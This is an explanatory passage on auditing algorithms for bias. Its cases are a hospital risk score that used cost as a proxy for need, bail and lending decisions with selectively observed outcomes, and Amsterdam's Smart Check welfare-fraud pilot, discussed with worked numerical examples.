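Selection rates would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the records and 17.7% of those selected, so the score selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. The impact ratio for white patients was 0.63, which would be evidence of adverse impact on white patients under the four-fifths rule. But Black patients at this hospital averaged 1.9 chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients, and their higher selection rate didn't fully reflect that difference.

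### Why an audit against cost would have passed the score

An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong, because the score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

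But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients' care. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on several possible causes, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

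Suppose that need is the cost of the care a patient would receive with good access. Then, for each patient:

need = actual cost + error

The error is the care that the patient needed but didn't get. If the score predicts cost accurately in both groups, then among patients with the same score:

average need in a group = score + average error in that group

The difference in need between the groups at that score therefore equals the difference between their average errors. An audit that compares scores with actual cost can't detect this difference, because actual cost doesn't include the error.

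In this example, each group has three patients. Everyone in group A gets the care they need, and everyone in group B gets $2,000 less care than they need. The program takes patients with a predicted cost of at least $8,000.

| Predicted cost | Actual cost | Need in group A | Need in group B | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 | No |
| $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
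| $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | Yes |

Every prediction is exactly right, and the program selects two of the three patients in each group, so the impact ratio is 1. But it accepts a patient from group A who needs $8,000 of care and rejects a patient from group B with the same need. If the program selected everyone who needed at least $8,000 of care, it would take two patients from group A and all three from group B.

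The harm arises because cost understates need more in one group than in the other. If everyone in both groups got $2,000 less care than they needed, cost would still rank patients in the right order.

### Three scores from the same data

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data to see how much the choice of outcome mattered. The models differed only in what they predicted: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. The table covers the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

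| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubles the Black share of the group. The new group includes fewer of the most expensive patients, so it accounts for 12.1% of total costs instead of 16.5%. But it accounts for almost as much of the avoidable costs, 18.2% compared with 18.7%. Programs like this one work mainly by preventing the emergencies behind avoidable costs, so the hospital would have given up very little by switching.

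The manufacturer had reasonable grounds for choosing cost. Insurance claims record it well, and saving money was one of the program's aims. The Society of Actuaries also judged accuracy by how well algorithms predicted cost when it evaluated ten widely used ones, including this one.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each score band would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9%.

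After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The reduction is encouraging, but a model trained partly to predict health should do better on a measure of health, so blood tests not used in training would be a stronger check.

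### Testing a measure without the true outcome

There is no record of true need to check cost against. Social scientists have long had the same difficulty with concepts such as intelligence and social class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social scientists' methods to algorithms, with the hospital score as one example. They treat validity as a matter of degree, and an auditor supports a claim of validity with several kinds of evidence.

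An auditor can begin without any data by comparing the measure, cost, with the concept it stands for, illness. Cost depends on how ill patients are and on how easily they can get care. Anyone who knew that access differed by race could have predicted, before the software selected any patients, that the score would understate illness among patients with less access.

Next, the auditor can check whether the measure agrees with other measures. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with unvalidated measures can create a false sense of security. Ten algorithms that all predict cost may agree closely and still underestimate the needs of the same patients.

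A measure should also not track something it isn't supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach consider it a warning sign that only 18% of the patients selected by the hospital score were Black. But Black patients made up about 12% of the patients in the study, so that figure is weak evidence unless the auditor also knows how ill the patients were.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this kind of check into a statistical test. The auditor lists one or more acceptable outcome proxies, such as grades and later employment for a university admissions tool, and one thing the tool should not predict, such as race. The tool passes only if its prediction error for race is significantly larger than its error for every acceptable proxy. A tool with too little data doesn't pass, as in an equivalence test. In Coston's admissions example, the algorithm passed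 for gender but not for race.

This test could easily miss the problem with the hospital score, which contained little information about race. The average score was at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for white patients. The bias was in the relationship between cost and illness. If the records allowed it, an auditor would do better to test whether the score predicted access to care more accurately than health.

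Auditors can also check the score against later events. Two groups of patients with the same score should go on to have similar rates of hospitalization, organ failure and death. The most serious events can take years to occur, so auditors often rely on earlier signals such as blood pressure, which adds an assumption about how well those signals predict the later harm.

Any of these comparisons can look good on average even if the measure means different things for different groups. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height on dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more. Self-reported height would still separate tall people from short people fairly well, but it would overstate the average difference between men and women. To find such errors, an auditor needs a better measure, such as the hospital's blood tests, for at least some people in each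 group, and must compare its results across groups for people with the same score.

Finally, Jacobs and Wallach treat the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity. Care management programs tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home. Enrolled patients could therefore have higher costs the next year and keep their high scores, while patients with poor access to care stay below the cut-off.

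Whether overestimating or underestimating risk harms patients also depends on what the score is used to decide. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* describes a study of 166,751 intensive-care patients in which several severity scores overestimated the risk of death for Black and Hispanic patients. That error would give them higher priority in a program that offers extra care, but they could be denied treatment in a crisis, when hospitals may give scarce treatment to the patients most likely to survive.

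### From a vague idea to a number

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) develop this argument about generative AI and note that it applies to other systems too. They distinguish four levels that developers often conflate: a broad concept, a precise definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements.

For the hospital, the broad concept might be "patients who need more help". A precise definition might be "patients whose chronic conditions are likely to get worse this year without extra care". The instruments would be the tests, records and software that estimate this risk, and the measurements would be the patients' scores. The score's developers went almost directly from the broad concept to an instrument that predicted cost.

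A written definition lets people who can't read the code take part in the debate. A nurse or a patient can point out that it ignores people who can't take time off work to see a doctor. The definition also helps an auditor locate the fault. The auditor can concentrate on the instruments if the definition is sound, but better software won't fix a wrong definition.

Wallach and colleagues add that a measure validated for one purpose needs new checks when someone uses it for another. Predicted cost may help an insurer plan next year's budget, even if it is a poor way to choose patients.

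Even when the goal is to set payments, relying on past costs can perpetuate past neglect. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, adjusts its payments to private health plans based on the expected cost of their members' care. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) used data on 4.4 million people to test formulas that aim for fairer spending on racial and ethnic minorities. Two methods met their spending targets without making the payment system less accurate overall.

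### Audits that use more than one outcome

More recent work confirms that an auditor's conclusion can depend on which outcome the auditor measures. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, applied a new method to insurance claims, using the same three outcomes as Obermeyer and colleagues. The method estimates how many examples a model needs to learn the patterns in each group's records. If that number differs between Black and white patients in the same risk category, the category may contain different kinds of patients.

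The comparison needed only 1,024 patients, half Black and half white. When total cost defined the high-risk category, the groups differed by 0.47 on the method's logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), which means one group's records required about 39% more examples. The groups also differed significantly when avoidable cost defined the category. With chronic conditions, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so the groups may have differed, but by clearly less than with total cost.

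An auditor can use the method to see that an outcome may be a bad proxy before anyone builds a score. The evidence is indirect, though, because records can be hard for a model to learn for reasons unrelated to how ill the patients are.

*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework to a Population Health Predictive Model* checked a model's predictions of emergency visits and unplanned hospitalizations separately. Asian American and Pacific Islander patients and multiracial patients had more emergency visits than white patients with the same predicted risk, while Black and Hispanic patients had more unplanned hospitalizations. An audit of only one outcome would have missed some of these groups.

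The study presents the hospitalization result as slightly better accuracy for Black and Hispanic patients, because the model overestimated everyone's risk and these patients' actual rates came closer to its predictions. But the same result may be a problem for a program that ranks patients. If Black patients go to the hospital more often than white patients with the same score, they should rank higher than they do.

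### When every available measure is biased

The alternatives to cost may have the same flaw. A count of diagnosed conditions also depends partly on access to care, because a patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes a study of asthma predictions in which relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorest children, compared with 24% of better-off children.

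Unequal access to care can even create false medical patterns. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinus infections and accidental injuries predicted strokes, probably because people who use a lot of health care are more likely to have any of these, including strokes, on record.

Physical measurements can also be biased. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to estimate blood oxygen, have given racially biased readings because of differences in skin, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*.

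No measure in a hospital's records is free of bias, as the objection says, but an auditor can often work out the direction of the bias. If doctors miss more illnesses in Black patients than in white patients, the true gap is larger than the recorded one of 4.8 conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for white patients. Differences in diagnosis could account for the whole gap only if doctors were about a fifth less likely to diagnose a white patient's conditions than a Black patient's, and poor access to care for Black patients would produce the opposite pattern.

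Blood test results don't depend on a doctor's judgment the way diagnoses do, but the hospital has them only for patients who were tested. If Black patients tended to get tested only when they were seriously ill, the results would exaggerate the gap in health, whereas underdiagnosis would make the gap in chronic conditions look too small. Since both measures show that Black patients were sicker at equal scores, neither bias can easily explain the whole result.

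Agreement between measures is much less informative when they share an error. Total cost, number of appointments and number of prescriptions all rise when a patient sees doctors more often. Averaging them would reduce their separate errors but not the shared one.

Psychologists look for shared errors with a method that Coston describes briefly. They measure several traits with several methods, then check whether measurements of the same trait by different methods agree more closely than measurements of different traits by the same method. A hospital could measure diabetes and high blood pressure through both diagnoses and physical tests. If a diabetes diagnosis were more closely correlated with a diagnosis of high blood pressure than with high blood sugar on a test, the diagnoses might mainly reflect who sees a doctor. Some correlation between the two illnesses is normal because they often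 occur together.

The most direct solution is to collect a better measure of illness for a small random sample, including people who seldom see a doctor. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether Black and white patients with similar scores have the same average HbA1c. If results typically vary by about 1.5 percentage points from patient to patient, testing roughly 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.6 points. The hospital would have to work hard to reach everyone in the sample, because people who don't come in for the test may be the ones whose illnesses are missing from its records.

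## Bail and loan decisions: outcomes seen only for the people approved

Courts and lenders learn how a decision turned out only for the people they approve. Nobody observes whether a jailed defendant would have skipped trial or a refused applicant would have repaid. This is the problem of selective labels, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

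In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In New York City the hearing usually lasts a few minutes, and the average jail stay is about two months. The judge is supposed to release most people while limiting pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or, in most states, getting arrested for a new crime.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that a lender sees repayment only if an approved applicant also accepts the loan's terms. Applicants who take a better offer elsewhere are therefore missing from the repayment data.

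The gap in the records matters most when an organization wants to replace its current system. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) notes that the data for judging the new system comes from the old one. The records have no outcomes for people whom the new algorithm would approve but the old system refused.

### How the approved can mislead

Suppose an algorithm flags some defendants as high-risk, and an auditor wants to know how often it flags harmless people, meaning those who would commit no misconduct if released. Two groups each have 100 harmless defendants. In group A, judges release 80% of the flagged ones and 80% of the others. In group B, they release 30% of the flagged ones and 70% of the others.

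| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the algorithm | 30 | 50 |
| Flagged, but released by a judge | 24 | 15 |
| Not flagged, and released | 56 | 35 |
| True false positive rate | 30% | 50% |
| False positive rate among the released | 30% | 30% |

The algorithm wrongly flags far more people in group B, but the data on released defendants show no gap. Judges jailed most of the wrongly flagged people in group B, so the court never learned that those flags were wrong.

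The same behavior by judges can also make a gap appear where none exists. If the algorithm flagged 30 people in group B, as in group A, judges would release 9 of them and 49 of the other 70. The false positive rate among the released would be 9/58, or about 16%, and the algorithm would seem to favor group B.

The false positive rate measured among released people is correct for each group only if judges release that group's harmless people equally often whether or not the algorithm flags them. That is unlikely when the judge and the algorithm look at the same criminal record. In lending, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair an algorithm was for all applicants.

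### What the data allows without any assumptions

Suppose judges release 70% of defendants, and 20% of those commit misconduct. Out of every 100 defendants, the court then knows of 14 who committed misconduct and knows nothing about the 30 in jail. If none of the 30 would have committed misconduct, the rate for everyone is 14%. If all of them would have, it is 44%:

0.70 × 0.20 ≤ misconduct rate ≤ 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30

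Without assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, the range of possible misconduct rates is as wide as the share of defendants jailed, however many cases the auditor has. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. In their data, the misconduct rate if everyone were released could be anywhere from 20.4% to 43.7% for white defendants and from 23.1% to 53.6% for Black defendants. The rate for Black defendants could therefore be anywhere from 21 percentage points lower than the rate for white defendants to 33 points higher.

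An auditor can narrow the range by assuming something about the people in jail. If they are at least as risky as the people released, the range in the example shrinks from 14–44% to 20–44%. This assumption is easy to defend as long as judges predict risk better than chance. If the people in jail are also at most twice as risky, the upper limit falls to 0.14 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 26%. But the auditor has no data to show that "twice" is the right limit.

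The auditor can get a single number by making a stronger assumption. For each jailed person, the auditor finds released people with the same age, charge and record, and assumes the jailed person would have behaved the same way if released. This fails if judges consider information missing from the records, such as how a defendant behaves in court. It also fails if no similar person was released. In New York, for example, judges almost always deny bail in cases of murder, kidnapping or arson.

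De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker saw. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases where experts consistently agree. This is sensible if the experts agree because they are right, but the method would also add any prejudice they share to the data as fact.

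### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some judges release many more people than others. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, every judge sees a similar mix of defendants, so a lenient judge's cases show how some of the defendants jailed by a strict judge would have behaved if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues built a test on this idea.

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 252 commit misconduct. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 192 do. To test an algorithm, the auditor does the following:

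1. Start with the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all on record.
2. Have the algorithm rank them by risk, and "jail" the riskiest 100 on paper.
3. Count the misconduct among the remaining 800, and compare it with the strict judge's 192.

If 70 of the 100 had committed misconduct, 182 cases remain, and the algorithm does better than the strict judge. The auditor also knows that the other 30 were harmless and can check whether the algorithm would have jailed harmless people from one group more often than from another.

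The test works because it only moves people from release to jail, so it can't evaluate an algorithm that would release any of the 100 people the lenient judge jailed. It also depends on how many cases the most lenient judges heard, and they may have heard few involving a small group.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied this reasoning to New York City, where state law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk. They divided judges into five bands by leniency, comparing only judges who worked in the same courthouse on the same day of the week in the same month.

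Compared with the most lenient band of judges, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. They could have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 6.3%, if they had chosen the people the algorithm ranked as riskiest. This comparison would be distorted if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants, but the researchers present evidence that they weren't.

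Their better-known estimates depend more on assumptions. They calculate that an algorithm could cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail 42% fewer people without increasing missed dates. Both policies would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to infer those people's behavior from that of similar people who were released. They found qualitatively similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about information that judges saw but the records lacked.

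To test whether such hidden information helped judges, they also trained a model to imitate judges' decisions using only the records. The model chose better than the judges, which suggests that whatever else swayed the judges was mostly noise. Results for the riskiest 1% of defendants also support this. Judges released almost half of them, and 56% of those released missed court. The algorithm had predicted 63% for the whole group, so judges may have picked out only slightly safer people.

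Kleinberg and colleagues found that, compared with judges, an algorithm could reduce both missed court dates and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. This comparison doesn't show whether the algorithm treats Black and white defendants alike when they pose the same risk.

### Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone

Arnold and colleagues measured disparate impact in judges' bail decisions. They define it as the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct if released. Courts would see every defendant's outcome only if a judge released everyone. No judge does, so the researchers used the pattern across actual judges to estimate what the outcomes would be under such a judge.

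Suppose judges who release 70% of defendants see misconduct from 20% of those they release. Judges who release 80% see 24%, and judges who release 90% see 28%. The misconduct rate rises by 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the release rate, so a judge who released everyone would see about 32%.

An auditor who distrusts the line can use the 90% judges alone. Of all their defendants, 25.2% had known misconduct and 10% have no outcome data, so the true rate is between 25.2% and 35.2%. This range is a third as wide as the original, and it assumes only that these judges had a typical mix of cases.

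In New York, the researchers had 268 judges, and fitted the pattern separately for each race in three ways:

| Method | Misconduct risk, white | Misconduct risk, Black | Release gap at equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Line that gives nearby judges more weight | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

Once the auditor has the average risk for each race, the rest is arithmetic:

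release rate of harmless people = share released without misconduct / (1 − average risk)

Judges released 76.7% of white defendants. Of all white defendants, 20.4% were released and committed misconduct, so 56.3% were released and did not. White defendants' average risk of misconduct was 34.6%, which means 65.4% would not commit misconduct if released. Judges released 86% of that group (0.563 / 0.654). The same calculation gives 82% for Black defendants. Among people who would commit misconduct, judges released 59% of white defendants and 53% of Black defendants.

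Weighting these two gaps by how common each kind of defendant is gives an overall gap of about 4.7 points. After adjusting for differences between courtrooms and dates, Arnold and colleagues estimate that this gap accounts for 4.2 points of the total 6.8-point release gap. By this estimate, the most cautious of their three, differences in risk explain only about 38% of the total gap. To close the rest, judges would have had to release roughly 2,600 more Black defendants each year.

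The researchers chose not to adjust for defendants' criminal records. A record may reflect where police patrol as well as what a person did, so adjusting for it can hide part of the disparity. When they did adjust for records and charges, the disparity fell by 0.7 points.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the shape of the line. For the gap to disappear, Black defendants' risk would have to be about 17 points higher than white defendants', almost twice the largest estimate in the table. Bounds calculated without using a line, based on judges who release about 90% of defendants, put the gap between 4 and 7 points.

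The researchers also tested their method on a quantity they already knew. They used the records to predict every defendant's risk, hid the predictions for those in jail, and extended the line. The resulting estimates were close to the true averages, although the 95% confidence interval for white defendants narrowly missed the true value.

### What the method found about an algorithm

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the same cases to audit an algorithm they had built. They trained it on released defendants without using race, and set it to release 73% of people, the same share as the city's judges.

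To audit an algorithm, the auditor also needs to estimate, for each race, the share of all defendants whom the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct. The researchers did this by extending a second line across judges, and got 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants.

The algorithm would release white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A simpler model, similar to a widely used risk tool, produced a gap of 6.7 points.

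Most of the 7.9-point gap comes from people who would commit misconduct. Dividing the shares above by average risk shows that the algorithm would release about 65% of such white defendants (0.226 / 0.346) and 49% of such Black defendants (0.213 / 0.436). Among people who would not commit misconduct, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero, so an auditor who checked only whether they were wrongly jailed could have missed the disparity. People who would commit misconduct may attract less sympathy, but Black defendants who would miss court are still jailed more often than white defendants who would do the same.

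An audit of released defendants alone would have given an estimate only 1.2 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), reports a similar result for risk scores. A conventional score was 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the score's mean squared error by about 12% but barely changed the racial gap.

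In New York, selective labels distorted the measured gap only slightly for these algorithms. An auditor elsewhere couldn't assume the same, because the distortion depends on whom the local judges jail. The researchers could tell it was small only because they had a way to correct for it.

### When judges differ in more than leniency

Comparisons between judges are valid only if each judge gets a similar mix of cases. New York rotates judges through shifts, and defendants see whichever judge is working soon after their arrest. Arnold and colleagues found no significant relationship between defendants' characteristics and how lenient their judge was, and most of the differences were small.

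The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding who goes free. Posting bail gives defendants a reason to return to court, so a judge who requires money bail more often might see fewer missed court dates among equally risky people. About 14% of New York defendants went free after posting bail. Arnold and colleagues cite two studies of a similar setting that found no separate effect of the bail amount.

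Judges also differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three judges who each decide whether 600 negligent people and 400 careful people are liable for an accident:

| | Negligent people found liable | Careful people found liable | Total found liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 570 | 20 | 59% |
| Judge 2 | 420 | 120 | 54% |
| Judge 3 | 330 | 180 | 51% |

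Judge 1 seems the strictest, but Judge 3 is nine times as likely to find careful people liable. A researcher who ranked the judges from strict to lenient and assumed that everyone fares better with a more lenient judge would be wrong about the careful people.

In the bail example, the line could give the wrong estimate if judges differ in skill. If the judges who release 90% of defendants are also the best at spotting risk, they might see misconduct from 26% of the people they release instead of 28%. The line would then reach about 29% at full release, below the true figure of 32%. If this happened for only one race, the error would also distort the estimated racial gap.

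The method of Arnold and colleagues allows judges to differ in skill. In a simple model they describe, a straight line is still correct if lenient and strict judges are equally skilled on average. A curve can be correct if skill changes steadily with leniency. In the New York data, the straight line and the curve gave almost the same gap.

A judge might also be strict about drugs and lenient about theft. *Multi margin selection in leniency designs* models judges whose ranking by leniency changes with the type of case. An auditor can check for this by repeating the comparison within each type of charge, although each comparison then has fewer cases. Arnold and colleagues found a gap against Black defendants for every type of record or charge they examined, from 1.0 point for property offenses to 10.7 points for violent ones, though the estimate for violent offenses was imprecise.

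None of this corrects for a biased outcome proxy, such as cost in the hospital score. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behavior, part of the release gap will look justified by risk, and the audit will probably understate the disparity. An auditor can repeat the analysis with missed court dates as the outcome, since they depend less on the police. Arnold and colleagues got similar results for the risk scores either way.

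### Approving people in order to learn

Most lenders have no equivalent of randomly assigned judges, particularly if one algorithm makes every decision. They can instead approve some of the people they would normally refuse.

Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants, and 20% of those default. As with bail, the default rate for all applicants could be from 14% to 44%. The lender now picks 200 refused applicants at random and lends to them on its usual terms, and 80 of them default. The estimate for all applicants becomes 0.14 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 26%, with a sampling error of about 2 points either way. If the lender did the same in each of two groups, it could estimate the difference between their default rates to within about 3 points.

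Because the lender chose the 200 by lottery, its hidden reasons for refusing people can't bias the result. But the lottery has to include everyone the lender refused. If it includes only people who just missed the cut-off, the lender learns only about them. Outcomes are also missing for applicants who turn the loan down.

In *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025) study how an auditor can learn enough, at the lowest cost, to distinguish a system with no gap in approval rates between groups from one with a gap larger than a chosen threshold. The audit measures the gap separately for people who would repay and people who would default.

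Their cost model includes a small fee for each refused applicant's file that the audit opens and a larger amount for each refused applicant who gets a loan and defaults. If a file costs $50 and a default costs $5,000, an audit that opens 1,000 files and makes 400 loans, of which 120 default, costs $50,000 + $600,000 = $650,000.

For people in one group who would repay, the auditor needs:

approval rate = share of the group approved and repaying / share of the group who would repay

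The auditor can get the numerator from the lender's past records, but the denominator includes refused people, so the auditor has to lend to some of them. Das and colleagues work on one group and outcome at a time and lend only to refused applicants in that group. If the auditor instead lent to every refused applicant until each group had enough repayers and defaulters, loans to a large group would keep adding costs while the auditor waited for enough members of a small one.

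They prove that the number of outcomes the auditor must pay to see grows in proportion to:

share of the group refused / (share of the group with the outcome × threshold²)

Halving the threshold quadruples the required sample size, as in an ordinary power calculation. A group in which 5% would default needs a sample four times as large as a group in which 20% would, if the lender refuses both equally often. The researchers also prove that no method can do much better without assumptions about the data.

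The proof is more useful for planning an audit than for setting its budget. For two groups, a 10-point threshold and a 5% chance of error, the published stopping rule requires about 332,000 people with each outcome in each group, while ordinary power calculations for a gap of that size require hundreds. The rule requires so many because it must guarantee the result in every possible case. The researchers used much lower stopping points in their experiments.

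Those experiments used a census dataset on income and a dataset of law students. Both include everyone's outcome, so the researchers could hide the outcomes of people their classifier rejected and reveal them on request. Their method cost about half as much as the obvious approach. The experiments involved no actual loans, so the saving for a real lender is still unknown.

A second method is cheaper still, but it assumes that applicants' characteristics follow a known type of statistical distribution, with repayers and defaulters clearly separated. The auditor uses the approved applicants to estimate the distribution for all applicants, obtains a small number of real outcomes, and predicts the rest from the estimated distribution. The number of loans needed no longer depends on the threshold. In a test on artificial data built to fit these assumptions, the method underestimated the true gap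 by about 5 points. That would be a serious error in an audit with a 10-point threshold, and real applicants would fit the assumptions less well.

### Who bears the cost

The cost model includes only the lender's losses. It leaves out the interest from the 280 borrowers who repaid, which would offset part of the $650,000. It also leaves out the harm to the 120 borrowers who defaulted and may face debt collectors and damaged credit. A lender could reduce that harm by offering smaller loans and promising not to report defaults, although this might change how many people repay.

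A small lottery is probably worthwhile for many lenders. It gives some creditworthy people a loan they would not otherwise have received, and the lender can use what it learns to improve later decisions. But an outside auditor can't run one without the lender's cooperation, and US lenders now have less legal reason to cooperate.

Releasing jailed defendants by lottery is much harder to defend, because someone who never agreed to the experiment could become the victim of a crime. But jail also harms defendants who would have committed no misconduct if released, and nobody sees how they would have behaved. The New York estimates imply that about 35% of jailed defendants are in this group.

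Courts can also learn from rule changes made for other reasons, without running a lottery. If a city stopped jailing people for a certain charge, the next year's records would show how people it would previously have jailed behave when released. The auditor would have to assume that defendants were otherwise similar before and after the change, and would learn only about that charge.

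## A welfare-fraud pilot in Amsterdam: checking for bias as results arrive

An organization that lacks outcome data for a new system can collect some by piloting it on real cases for a limited time. In 2023 the city of Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, an algorithm that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city had already corrected the model after an early test showed bias against migrants and men. In the pilot, the model seemed biased against non-migrants and women instead, and the city abandoned the project.

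Outsiders know a lot about Smart Check because the city let reporters test it. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent code, and officials ran it on the real data and returned the totals.

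### What the city wanted from the model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025, reprinted from MIT Technology Review) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

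The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening so that the city could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It also hoped to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess (Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025)).

The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and past benefits, and flagged any score above 0.56. It didn't use gender, nationality or age. An employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, and staff made the final decision on benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register.

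The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. As with bail and loans, the city knew the outcome only for people it had chosen to investigate. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that the label was partly subjective, so the model could have learned the caseworkers' prejudices.

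### Choosing which wrong flags to count

The city judged fairness by the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. Lighthouse Reports compares it with other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
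| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and better on the last. No correction could make the groups equal on all four as long as they differ in how often their applications contain real problems.

The city's measure, the false positive share, suits a pilot because it requires outcomes only for flagged people, whom staff check anyway. To calculate the false positive rate, in the third row, the city would also need to know how many unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong. But the false positive share can understate the risk to honest people in a group where more applications have problems. The table implies that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong. Among all applicants, the model wrongly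 flagged non-Dutch people 1.3 times as often as Dutch people. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, it flagged non-Dutch people 1.7 times as often.

### The first test and the correction

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

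The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organizations do. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose the data has 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones. The city can count each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that each group has a weighted total of about 50 problem cases. It then counts each remaining Western applicant as 0.83 and each remaining non-Western applicant as 1.25. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat facts associated with nationality as signs of a problem.

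After the correction, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Men were still at a disadvantage. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other people, and that gap grew.

Such side effects are common enough to expect. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) tested the method on a different model. It reduced missed cases in groups where the predicted event was less common, by 11.2 percentage points for minority groups, but increased them in groups where the event was more common, particularly small ones. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model corrected for nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, for example.

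### What happened in the pilot

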